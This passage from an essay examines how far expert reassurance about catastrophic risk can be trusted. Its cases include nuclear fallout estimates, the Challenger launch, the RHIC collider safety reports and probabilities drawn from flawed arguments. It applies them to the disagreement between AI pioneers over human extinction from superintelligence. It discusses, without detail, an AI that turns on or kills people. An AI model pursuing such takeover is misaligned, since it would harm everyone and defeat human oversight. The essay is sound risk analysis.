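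The National Cancer Institute published its results in 1997. According to CDC's *Summary of the National Cancer Institute Report*, the investigators studied the ninety tests that had released almost all the iodine from the Nevada test site. They used old measurements of fallout and rainfall to estimate how much iodine had reached cows' milk in each county, and diet surveys to calculate how much each age group had swallowed. The average American thyroid received about 20 milligrays, or roughly two roentgens. A child born in Salt Lake City in October 1951 received about 130 milligrays, while a father born in 1927 received 17.

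In a separate analysis, Charles Land used these doses to predict 49,000 extra cases of thyroid cancer over the lifetimes of the people exposed, with a range from 11,300 to 212,000. He assumed that risk was proportional to dose, that only people exposed before age 20 were at risk, and that a dose from iodine was about two-thirds as harmful as the same dose of X-rays. If it is only a tenth as harmful, his estimate falls to 7,500.

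*Exposure of the American People to Iodine-131 from Nevada Nuclear-Bomb Tests* (1999), a review by the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, found the National Cancer Institute's methods generally reasonable. But cancer records showed little sign of a widespread increase, so the reviewers thought the true number of cases was probably in the lower part of the estimated range. They added that this kind of thyroid cancer seldom kills, and that 90% of patients are alive thirty years after diagnosis.

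Even the low end of Land's range, 11,300 cases in one country from one test site, exceeds the 10,000 that Teller and Latter estimated for the whole world. They counted only leukaemia and bone cancer, but radiation causes about ten times as many cancers of solid organs as cases of leukaemia, according to *Is it Safe?* (Casey-Maslen, Østern and colleagues, 2025).

The same study, for the charity Norwegian People's Aid, contains the most recent estimate of deaths from all atmospheric tests, at least two million from cancer over time. Tilman Ruff, who wrote the health chapter, multiplied the collective dose, which is the sum of everyone's individual doses, by the risk of fatal cancer per sievert. The collective dose from the tests is about 30 million person-sieverts, most of which people have yet to receive. A risk of about 5% per sievert gives 1.5 million deaths, and the higher risk that a 1991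 commission used gives 2.4 million. Ruff expects a similar number of deaths from heart attacks and strokes.

Most of these deaths lie far in the future. Carbon-14, which remains radioactive for thousands of years, accounts for 85% of the long-term dose. The total therefore depends on how many people will be alive in several thousand years and whether cancer will still kill them, which nobody knows. The 1991 commission's figure for deaths up to 2000, about 430,000, is a fairer test of what Teller said in 1958. All countries' atmospheric tests had a combined yield of 440 megatons. At 200 cases per megaton, Teller and Latter's method gives at most 88,000 cases, and fewer in practice because only part of the yield came from fission. At 1,000 cases per megaton, their upper figure, it gives at most 440,000. Their range was wide enough to include roughly the later estimate, but the comparison with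 an ounce of fat was based on the idea that the danger was small.

### What remains disputed about low doses

All these totals assume that harm is proportional to dose even at very low doses. The biologist Edward Lewis gave this assumption strong support in May 1957, when he showed in Science that leukaemia rose in proportion to dose in four groups of people exposed to radiation. Caron calls this the first serious challenge to the belief in a threshold, a dose below which radiation causes no cancer. Lewis's subjects had received much more radiation than fallout delivers, so applying his findings to fallout still meant extrapolating to lower doses.

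Official risk estimates rest mainly on studies of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors, who received their doses in less than a second. nuclear-news' *US Million Person Study on low dose rate exposures to radiation* (2026) lists this difference in speed among the reasons to doubt that the results apply to people exposed slowly. The American study of a million people might narrow the uncertainty, but it had not produced an overall estimate of risk by September 2026.

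Ruff considers the evidence conclusive that no dose is safe, whereas the reviewers in 1999 reported that scientists disagreed about whether the smallest doses of iodine-131 cause any cancer. The idea that low doses are beneficial has much less support. In *The Trump administration's reckless attack on radiation protection will have long-term consequences*, the physicist Frank von Hippel (2026) describes it as a fringe theory to which the administration is now giving visibility. Pauling himself thought there was a very small chance that low doses slightly benefit the people exposed, though not their descendants.

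Teller was right in 1958 that fallout had not been proved to cause cancer, and a careful scientist could still say the same about the smallest doses. He was wrong to present harm and benefit as comparable possibilities. He had even less excuse when it came to inherited damage, since he and Latter wrote in their book that there was little doubt that any amount of radiation could cause mutations.

### Mistaken science, professional interest or a judgement about the Soviet Union

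Mistaken science explains part of Teller's position. He was a physicist writing about medicine, he left out most kinds of cancer, and he relied too heavily on data from three cities and some mice. But he understood the main argument against him and calculated 10,000 possible cases from it. He was not claiming that nobody would die, just as Fermi did not mean "impossible" when he said "remote," but readers of Teller's line about the ounce could not have guessed that his estimate was so high.

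Teller did take the danger of radioactivity from reactors seriously. In the same book, he and Latter warned that an accident at a large nuclear reactor could endanger people over hundreds of square miles, and that with reactors "we dare not use the method of trial and error". He may have worried more about reactors than about fallout only because the doses involved were larger. But one would also expect this difference if his wish to keep testing bombs influenced his view of fallout, since he did not need to defend reactors to continue the tests.

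Professional interest is the least flattering explanation. Teller had championed the hydrogen bomb and a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, which would have had much less to do without tests. Libby's position was worse, because the law required the Atomic Energy Commission both to develop nuclear weapons and to protect the public from them. In 1955 the commission kept the geneticist Hermann Muller, who had won a Nobel Prize for showing that X-rays cause mutations, from speaking at a conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy. Its stated reason was that his paper mentioned Hiroshima. This suggests that the commission was protecting its programme, but it is not evidence that Teller's private beliefs differed from what he said.

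It is hard to tell whether Teller defended nuclear testing because weapons were his career or because of the convictions that led him to that career. He left Germany to escape the Nazis years before anyone could build a nuclear bomb, and he later built weapons partly because he feared dictatorships.

The value judgement explains Teller's policy best, because the policy did not depend on fallout being harmless. If tests prevented a Soviet conquest or a nuclear war, he could accept 10,000 cancers and still want testing to continue. The philosopher Sidney Hook said this openly when he called the effects of fallout "part of the tragic costs of freedom". Someone who agrees with Hook does not need to argue that fallout is no more dangerous than a wristwatch. Teller used both arguments, and the one about freedom gave him a motive to make the harm sound smaller than he estimated it to be.

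Gormley and Fellet find some merit in the debate because neither man pretended to be detached, so viewers could recognise what they heard as informed opinion shaped by personal values, and because the moderator left the decision to the public. This fairly describes the argument about the Soviet Union. It fits the claims about health less well, because a viewer who knew that Teller loved freedom still could not tell how much this had influenced his remark that radiation might be helpful.

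Many people chose the scientist whose politics they shared. In a letter printed in Time's *Fallout Fallout*, Edwin McDowell of Philadelphia wrote that he would rather trust his nuclear future to Teller than to Pauling, because Pauling had leaned to the left for so long. McDowell may have been right about the Soviet threat, but Pauling's politics had no bearing on how strontium affects bones.

In 1954 the geneticist Alfred Sturtevant had separated the question of whether fallout was harmful from the question of whether testing was justified. He told a scientific meeting that radiation from the tests would certainly cause harmful mutations, but that the gains might still be worth the risk. He objected only to Strauss's denial that there was a risk. An opponent could not easily dismiss this as anti-bomb propaganda, because Sturtevant was not asking anyone to stop testing.

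### What a builder knows about side effects

Teller was reliable on the physics of fallout. Pauling used almost the same doses, and his estimate of the harm from carbon-14 came close to one that scientists at the Atomic Energy Commission made independently. The two sides disagreed about what the radiation did to people, which geneticists understood better than the designers of the bomb. This supports Yampolskiy's point that building a technology is a different skill from judging its dangers.

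In October 1956 ten physicists at Caltech, including some who had worked on the wartime bomb, publicly supported an American halt to testing for as long as no other country tested. Teller's case therefore does not show that the people who build a technology always play down its side effects. Caltech's president replied to the physicists that scientists had no special competence in diplomacy. He was right, and Teller had no special competence to judge Soviet intentions either.

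Fallout is a poor analogy for the risk of human extinction from AI. In 1958, people received about fifty times as much radiation from natural sources as from the tests, and humanity had always survived that natural radiation. Fallout at anything like the 1958 level could not have wiped out the species, whatever it did to individuals, so an assurance only that fallout would not cause extinction would have been correct. There is no comparable natural baseline for judging the risk from superintelligence.

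Governments could also change course after the harm had begun. The United States and the Soviet Union suspended tests in November 1958, resumed them in 1961, and in 1963 agreed with Britain to stop testing in the atmosphere. France and China continued, and the last atmospheric test took place in 1980. Carbon-14 from the tests is still in circulation, but people were alive to measure it and to stop adding more. Hook's argument also assumes survivors, since a country can accept some deaths for the sake of freedom only if most of its people live to enjoy it.

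Pauling and Teller disagreed partly about whether to present an agreed number as the risk to each person or as the total number of people harmed. LeCun and Hinton's disagreement is not of this kind, so the fallout dispute is a closer analogy for harms that AI spreads thinly over many people. If a fault in a chatbot seriously hurts one user in 100,000, its makers can truthfully call the problem very rare, but in a service with a billion users it will hurt 10,000 people.

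## How sure an expert must be before a catastrophe can be set aside

A rare fault in a chatbot can harm thousands of people because a small chance is multiplied by a large number of users. The same calculation applies to an event that would kill everyone at once. About eight billion people are alive, so a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction means 8,000 expected deaths. Even if an expert is 99.9999% sure that a technology is safe, most people would think the remaining risk worth reducing.

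The more disastrous a failure would be, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. The philosopher Huw Price calls this rule "big bang, low bar", and *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) presents it as ordinary safety practice. The bar is the probability at which a danger starts to deserve attention, and for human extinction it is very low. Under this rule, people who dismiss a danger have to show that its probability is below the bar, whereas someone who asks for precautions only has to show that nobody has done so.

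The rule governs conduct, so a person can break it and still be right about the facts. A drunk driver who says he will get home safely is usually correct, but he has still risked other people's lives. Price and Connelly quote the philosopher Heather Douglas, who says that society expects people "to consider the consequences of error" and has laws against reckless driving for that reason. Price and Connelly take no side on whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Even if LeCun turned out to be right that it won't, they could still say he had dismissed the danger on too little evidence.

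### *Challenger* and the editorial in *Nature*

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded after launch, killing its crew of seven. The O-rings, elastic seals in its booster rockets, had failed after a freezing night. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, which supplied them, had warned managers six months earlier that a seal failure could cause a catastrophe. The day before the launch, he and four colleagues argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay. NASA officials objected, and one asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" The managers then overruled their engineers.

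NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100. The shuttles flew 135 missions and lost two crews, so the engineers were much closer. But the case for delay did not depend on the engineers being right. Waiting for warmer weather would have embarrassed NASA and cost it some money, whereas a failed seal would kill seven people. Under Price's rule, the managers had to show that the seals would hold in the cold, and they had no evidence of this.

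Before the *Challenger* disaster, the people who had designed the system gave a warning and managers dismissed it, so the case is not an example of pioneers failing to see the dangers of their own work. LeCun could cite it to support his view that those who build a machine understand its safety best. Price and Connelly acknowledge that it was unusually clear who the experts were, and that AI has no equivalent of the institutions that were supposed to decide whether the shuttle could fly.

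Price and Connelly think other influential bodies, including the journal Nature, must take on that responsibility for now. In a 2023 editorial against talk of an AI doomsday, Nature called "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk unconstructive and asked for discussion of "actual risks" instead. Price and Connelly reply that people can worry about both kinds of risk at once. They also argue that Nature could not possibly have the expertise to rule out a danger that some of the field's leading scientists take seriously, and that dismissing it was "inappropriate and irresponsible". Nature printed their letter, *AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well* (2023), that October. Both men have directed Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so they have an interest in the subject's standing, as Nature's editors noted that technology companies do.

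Their criticism is fair to the word "fearmongering", which implies that the danger is unreal, but less fair to the editorial's reasons, which were about the effects of doomsday talk. Besides worrying about competition between nations, Nature complained that such talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. An editor could believe there is a 1% chance of extinction and still think that frightening headlines increase that chance. Price's rule forbids ignoring the risk, but it doesn't show that publicity is the best way to reduce it.

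Price and Connelly also suggest a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species, based on airline safety. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one in every 10 million flights. By their own rule this limit seems too generous, because an air crash kills at most a few hundred people, while a 1 in 10 million chance of killing eight billion amounts to 800 expected deaths. They also do not say whether the limit covers each new AI system, each year or the whole future of the technology.

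### When the safety argument may be wrong

A calculation seems better able than an opinion to show that a risk is below the bar. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take a tiny calculated probability at face value. A report that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion gives that figure on the assumption that its own argument is sound. To find the whole risk, a reader has to add the risk that remains if the argument is flawed:

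P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here X means that the catastrophe happens, A means that the argument is sound, and P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true.

Suppose the report's figure is one in a billion, the chance of a flaw in its argument is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw is also 1 in 1,000. The first part of the sum is just under one in a billion. The second is 1 in 1,000 times 1 in 1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw, so using a better instrument or a longer calculation to reduce the report's figure to one in a trillion would barely change the total.

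The formula also applies to experts who call a disaster impossible, as Bethe did about igniting the atmosphere. Their claim makes the first half of the sum zero, so the whole risk depends on how likely they are to be wrong and what would happen if they were.

Assuming a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers that estimated between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if every journal's papers received as much scrutiny as those in the best journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, though physics may have a lower rate of error than medicine.

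An argument can fail because its theory, model or arithmetic is wrong. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated that the earth was 20 to 40 million years old, using a theory that was wrong because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the earth. The designers of Castle Bravo had a faulty model, which left out a reaction. An arithmetical error destroyed a Mars spacecraft in 1999, when one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

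Doubt about an argument can lower a middling estimate of risk as easily as raise it, but it is likely to raise an estimate of one in a billion, because almost any other figure is higher. The same allowance for error might move an estimate of 10% only to 10.001%. The correction therefore matters a great deal for LeCun's assurance and hardly at all for Hinton's warning. It would also lower an estimate close to certainty, such as Yudkowsky's statement, quoted by AI Impacts, that a powerful AI built with current techniques would be "roughly certain to kill everybody".

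### The collider reports of 1999

Physicists have estimated the odds of a feared extinction at least once. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. That July the physicist Frank Wilczek discussed a hypothetical danger from such machines in Scientific American. He described a disaster as "not plausible", according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), but reporters started calling anyway. Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to write a report on whether the collider could destroy the world.

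The main concern was the strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the two kinds of quark in ordinary nuclei. A negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb a nucleus, grow, and might eventually consume the earth. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999) lists four conditions for this. Strange matter must be stable in bulk, small lumps of it must last long enough to matter, a collider must be able to make one, and its stable form must have a negative charge. Physicists in the field thought each condition unlikely, and the committee concluded that theory alone could exclude the danger.

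The committee also looked for evidence that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon for about five billion years without destroying it. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, noticed a gap in this argument. A strangelet made when a cosmic ray hits the Moon would probably move so fast that it would break up in the lunar soil. RHIC's two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet made there could be almost at rest and survive.

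Dar and colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Any slow strangelets made in these collisions would drift into the gas that forms new stars, and would later cause those stars to explode. If p is the chance that one collision at RHIC makes a dangerous strangelet, a typical galaxy should lose about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p stars a year. Astronomers see about five exploding stars per galaxy every thousand years and would have noticed a 50% increase, so p must be below 10⁻¹⁹. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, which puts the chance of catastrophe over that time below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 2 in 100 million. Dar and colleagues called this "a safe and stringent upper bound".

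Three physicists had calculated an upper limit of 2 in 100 million on the chance that RHIC would kill everyone. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003) multiplied that limit by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that the authorities would never have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 members of the public, for example through radiation, and that a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone was therefore at least as unacceptable. Alvaro De Rújula, one of the three physicists, told New Scientist that multiplying the probability by the world's population was "absurd".

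Kent found a more obvious mistake in Dar and colleagues' statement that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". If the risk were as high as their upper limit, the collider would be expected to make one dangerous strangelet in that time, with a 63% chance of making at least one.

The committee's report had a similar problem. The committee wrote that some of its calculations about the Moon left "a comfortable margin of error", although one of them excluded only risks above about 1 in 10,000, which is equivalent to 600,000 expected deaths. Kent later guessed at the cause of the confusion. If RHIC were sure to make a dangerous strangelet, the Moon should have made about 10,000 of them, and its survival would be practically impossible. But if the chance at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, the Moon should have made only about one, with a 37% chance of making none, so its survival doesn't rule out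 a risk of that size.

After Kent's criticism, Busza and colleagues removed the reassuring phrase and refined the calculation. Their weakest limit fell to 1 in 100,000, equivalent to 60,000 expected deaths, and they declined to say what level of risk was acceptable. They conceded that there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit". For example, a strangelet might last long enough to be dangerous in a laboratory but decay before it could reach a star. Kent had examined such loopholes in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000). He complained that the government had relied partly on the original report when it approved the collider, and that Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version in April 2003.

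These figures are upper limits set by the astronomical evidence, and Kent stresses that they are not estimates. The true risk may well have been zero. He did not dispute the theoretical case against strangelets, which Busza and colleagues continued to find compelling. RHIC started up in 2000 and did no harm to the planet. The physicists were probably right that it was safe, but they were wrong to call the astronomical evidence sufficient by itself.

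Kent proposed a much stricter standard, based on British rules for nuclear waste, which limit the risk from certain accidents to one in a million a year. Such an accident would typically kill about five people. To be equally strict about an accident that would kill six billion, a regulator would have to keep the risk well below 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Kent then assumed that about 10 billion people at a time could live on earth for another billion years, each for a century, for a total of 10¹⁷ future lives. Counting those lives lowers the limit to 10⁻²².

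No single argument is likely to be reliable enough to meet either limit. Ord and colleagues count about thirty steps in the reasoning of Dar and his co-authors. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is far larger than the risk it was meant to exclude. Kent himself gave the committee's weakest limit as twice its true size in his paper, and he corrected the error only in 2015.

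But a flaw in a safety argument does not mean that the danger is real. In 2005, five years after RHIC started running, Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that the earth's survival was poor evidence of safety, since only survivors can observe it. They redid the analysis without that evidence and concluded that the risk from colliders was below one in a trillion a year, which was a stronger assurance than the original.

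### Whether the principle forbids everything

If every argument might contain a flaw, no argument can reduce a risk to zero. Even so, a strict bar need not stop all human activity, because it affects a choice only when there is some reason to think one option more dangerous than the other. Ord and colleagues give the example of someone about to drop a pencil. Nobody can prove that this will not destroy the world, but there is no plausible way it could, so holding on to the pencil is just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two possibilities cancel out. With strangelets, there was some reason to think one option more dangerous, though a weak one.

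Pascal's mugging is a harder case. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) credits this thought experiment to Yudkowsky and Bostrom. A stranger demands ten pounds and says that he will otherwise kill a quadrillion people in another universe. If the chance that he can do it is one in a trillion, refusing leads to 1,000 deaths on average, so anyone who simply multiplies probability by harm must pay. If the victim finds the threat less credible than that, the mugger can name a larger number. Most people think paying would be foolish. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) treats such cases as a serious difficulty for the standard theory of rational choice, under which people should rank their options by average outcome, and proposes a different theory.

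Price's rule looks vulnerable to the mugger, because the larger the threatened harm, the lower its probability must be before it can be set aside. But the harm from human extinction is limited. If the threshold is one expected death, the probability must be below about 1 in 8 billion for the people now alive, and a mugger cannot lower that figure by claiming more deaths. Counting future generations weakens this defence, because their number depends on guesses about the next billion years.

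Price and Connelly also distinguish AI from the mugging because the people who warn about it include leading scientists and are "not fringe figures". The probabilities these scientists give are not minuscule either. AI Impacts cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5% to 10%. If such figures are even roughly right, nobody needs to multiply a tiny probability by a vast harm to justify concern.

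This reply works for AI if the experts' figures mean something, which Ball and Marcus deny. It doesn't help with a risk such as RHIC's, where the probability was certainly small and the question was whether it was small enough. In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. That would let us ignore the mugger, but any cut-off is arbitrary, and small risks add up. A government that ignored every risk below one in a million could approve a thousand experiments at half that level and create a 1 in 2,000 chance of disaster.

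### Who sets the probabilities

The formula for flawed arguments requires the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, which nobody can calculate, as Ord and colleagues admit. When they applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, they supposed that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety report had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The collider would then be acceptable only if the chance of disaster, given a flaw, was below about 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume so low a figure without an argument, though a physicist could answer that they had no argument for a higher one.

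*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider, once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. That is not credible as an estimate of the whole risk, because the chance of an error in the physics must be vastly greater. Mangano's written study with Steven Giddings gave no number and was more persuasive. They argued that any black holes from the collider would evaporate. If they did not evaporate, they would keep an electric charge, and if such black holes were dangerous, ones made by cosmic rays would already have stopped inside the Earth and destroyed it. If that was wrong too, the survival of very dense stars showed that the black holes would grow too slowly to matter. If three arguments are independent and each has a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed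 is one in a million.

The formula gives a wide range of answers for AI. Someone who is 90% sure that LeCun's reasoning is sound, and who would otherwise put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, gets a risk of 1%. Someone who is 99.9% sure, and would otherwise put the chance at 1 in 1,000, gets one in a million. Both calculations are correct. A listener can use the formula to work out what he must believe in order to stop worrying, but it doesn't show whether those beliefs are justified.

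Price and Connelly advise listening to the experts, as far as anyone can tell who they are, and being suspicious of one's own reasons for disliking their message. This would have worked for *Challenger*. It is incomplete for AI, where the experts contradict one another and a listener could dislike either message, but it still has some force. Suppose a listener takes LeCun to mean that the risk is zero and trusts him a thousand times as much as Hinton, who says it is at least 10%. He is left with a risk of about 1 in 10,000, equivalent to 800,000 deaths. To get down to the 1 in 10 million that Price and Connelly borrow from aviation, he would have to trust LeCun a million times as much as Hinton.

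The same arithmetic gives more weight to higher estimates, however poor the reasons for them. If a crank is certain of doom and the listener gives him a one-in-a-million chance of being right, the resulting risk also exceeds the aviation limit. Anyone who follows Price's rule therefore has to decide which warnings to count before multiplying. Price and Connelly would count those of qualified scientists, but part of the dispute is whether skill at building AI qualifies anyone to forecast extinction.

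Kent recommended agreeing on acceptable limits before anyone proposes an experiment, and involving experts who have no stake in it. Brookhaven did neither, since its director picked the committee after the newspapers had taken up the story. There have been few attempts to set a limit for AI. AI Impacts found that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson might accept a risk as high as 2% if people would learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. That is equivalent to about 160 million deaths and is 200,000 times the aviation limit. Even Compton, who feared that Germany would get the bomb first, reportedly set his limit at three in a million.

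### The dangers of precaution

Precautions can also lead to deaths. Price and Connelly recognise this in two examples they take from Douglas. Emergency rooms test many healthy people with mild chest pain, because a needless test does little harm and a missed heart attack can kill. Criminal courts let some guilty people go free, because convicting the innocent is worse. In each case the right policy depends on how much harm both kinds of mistake do. But Price and Connelly do not estimate how much harm a false alarm about AI would do, and without that estimate their rule cannot determine how far precautions should go.

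Suppose a delay would halve a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. Among eight billion people, it would save 4,000 lives on average. If the delay also held back a medicine that would have saved 10,000, it would do more harm than good. Counting Kent's 10¹⁷ future lives would reverse the answer, since the same reduction in risk would then save 50 billion lives on average. But faster progress might also protect future generations, for example by preventing a pandemic that would otherwise wipe out humanity. Kent similarly accepted that RHIC's discoveries might one day save many lives, and that the chance of this was not necessarily small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. He added that such benefits could justify taking a risk but could not make the risk negligible.

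In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argue that the industry leaders who signed that year's one-sentence statement on extinction should shut down their data centres at once if they believe that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. This is a fair challenge to someone like Hubinger, who puts the chance above 10% and still works at Anthropic. It has less force against someone who puts the chance at 1 in 1,000, because a risk of that size could justify research and monitoring without justifying the closure of an industry.

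A more practical objection is that nobody knows which precautions would help. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that the unknowns grow so fast in longer forecasts that planning around them is impractical. This uncertainty is a reason to doubt that an expensive plan made today would reduce the danger, though not a reason to think the danger is small. As at Asilomar, the case is strongest for cheap, reversible measures, such as studying the danger.

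Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* recommends that policymakers and researchers spend most of their time on more urgent harms from AI, but says it is crucial that policymakers understand the existential threat. Following this advice would satisfy Price's rule, which forbids ignoring an improbable disaster but does not require making it the top priority.

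## What makes expert reassurance trustworthy, and whether AI's pioneers meet the test

Anyone who wants to take expert advice about AI still has to decide how far to believe LeCun and how far to believe Hinton. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) calls such a person a novice, someone who knows too little to judge the subject and has no time to learn it, yet must choose between two experts.

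Goldman compares a layperson choosing between disagreeing experts to a juror who hears conflicting accounts from two eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. In another example, a driver resting in a parked car with his eyes closed hears someone describe the passing traffic. He has some reason to believe the description until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

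Experts in a science are harder to check than eyewitnesses, but Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use:

1. the experts' arguments, including how well each answers the other's objections
2. agreement from other experts
3. appraisals by outsiders, such as degrees, prizes and professional reviews
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records

He warns that expert agreement is easy to overcount. Suppose each independent expert who endorses a claim doubles the odds that it is true. Ten of them would then multiply the odds by about 1,000. But if nine just repeat the first, all ten together only double the odds, because the nine would have agreed with him whether he was right or wrong.

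Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence. A novice who cannot calculate when an eclipse will happen can still check whether it happens on the day an astronomer predicts. An astronomer who is repeatedly right has shown that he knows something, even to people who could never follow his calculations.

### When intuition deserves trust

The psychologist Gary Klein admired the intuition of fire commanders, while his fellow psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting the errors of confident professionals. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular, so that the signs an expert notices predict what happens next, and the expert must have had a long time to learn those signs, with prompt and clear feedback.

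Chess players and firefighters meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters do not, however experienced they are. Kahneman and Klein also warn that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, and that professionals can have sound intuitions about some parts of their work but not others.

AI's pioneers fit this last description. People who train neural networks often learn within hours or days whether a change has helped, so decades of practice should give them a good sense of which networks will learn. But they have had no practice at predicting whether a superintelligence would turn on people, because none has ever existed. So LeCun's calm and Hinton's fear both fail the test as intuitions about extinction.

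Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, is more sceptical of experts in general. He argues that they are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices, so nobody should assume that an expert's opinion is better. That seems too sweeping, since a grandmaster's opinion of a chess position is worth more than a beginner's. His argument is much more plausible for subjects in which nobody gets feedback.

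The two conditions apply to intuition, and an expert can make up for poor intuition with an explicit argument. Bethe had never seen air catch fire, but he could calculate why it would not. An AI pioneer who lacks feedback about superintelligence could likewise earn trust with an argument that other people can check.

### The pioneers' forecasts

The three pioneers' best prediction was that neural networks would work. When they began, most AI researchers were writing programs that followed explicit rules, and they kept going through a lean period from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, an essay on how far to defer to them, counts this in their favour but suggests that they were right partly for the wrong reason. Hinton chose neural networks because they resembled the brain, but the networks' success probably owes more to the mathematics of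 representing information in a very large number of dimensions. A commenter replied that the pioneers had imitated the brain because it was capable, and had ended up with capable machines.

Selection bias is a further reason for caution. Many researchers of that generation backed other approaches with equal conviction, and some approach was likely to win eventually. Its backers would look far-sighted even if they had chosen by luck. Their persistence when most of their colleagues disagreed makes luck less likely, but one success, however large, is limited evidence of foresight.

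Their specific forecasts are easier to check. In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He called it obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. In 2025 The New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists than in 2016, and that they used AI as an assistant. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

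LeCun has made the opposite kind of mistake. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a machine trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Even a future "GPT-5000" would fail, he said, because no text explains something so obvious. Within fifteen months OpenAI's chatbots were answering such questions correctly. His example may by then have entered the text they learned from, but they could also answer variations on it.

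In 2023 he argued that language models were doomed because they produce answers one piece at a time, so small errors accumulate as they do in a plan with many steps. The argument assumes that a model can never notice and recover from a mistake. Models have since learned to do so often enough to complete long programs, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents kept a complicated joint project going for days.

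LeCun has had successes too. In 2016 he compared intelligence to a cake, in which learning from unlabelled data was the cake, learning from labelled examples was the icing, and learning from rewards was the cherry. Developers later built language models in roughly these proportions, at least at first. It is too early to judge the forecast he made at Davos in January 2025, that within five years nobody in their right mind would use language models as the central part of an AI system.

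Hinton, who now fears AI, expected too much of it, and LeCun, who does not, expected too little, so each man's errors fit his present opinion. But these predictions are famous mostly because they failed, so they have the same selection bias as the quotations from Rutherford and Fermi. Nobody appears to have scored all of either man's predictions.

The failures still cast doubt on particular arguments. LeCun's reassurance about present systems relies on claims about what language models cannot do, and two of his best-known claims of this kind were wrong. Hinton assumed that a machine that could read scans would soon replace radiologists, and overlooked how much else they do. Marcus accuses people who predict extinction of making a similar leap when they infer that an intelligent machine would have the power to kill everyone.

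### Whether disagreement is a sign of an immature field

The three pioneers shared the Turing Award for the same work, so outside recognition gives no reason to trust one of them over the others. The award does show that they are experts in neural networks. According to the essay on their authority, they are on a par with other experts in deep learning, but know less about the details of today's most advanced models than the people who build them. The essay also argues that there are "no real experts" in forecasting AI's future, or at least none comparable to the physicists who predicted what an atomic bomb could do.

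Goldman's definition of an expert supports this conclusion. He requires an expert to know a substantial number of truths about a subject and to be able to use them to answer new questions. Being slightly less mistaken than everyone else is not enough. Hinton and LeCun know far more than most people about how AI works, but both could fall short of this standard on superintelligence.

Agreement is no more help, since two of the three are alarmed and one is not. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, another page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, treats the split as a sign that the field is immature, because experts in a mature technical field do not disagree this much about how a machine will behave. Such immaturity would normally be comforting, since engineers cannot build a nuclear bomb without understanding it. AI companies, however, grow their systems by training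 them and do not understand the result. The supplement's analogy is a group of physicists who could grow ever larger bombs in the same way while still arguing about the basic principles.

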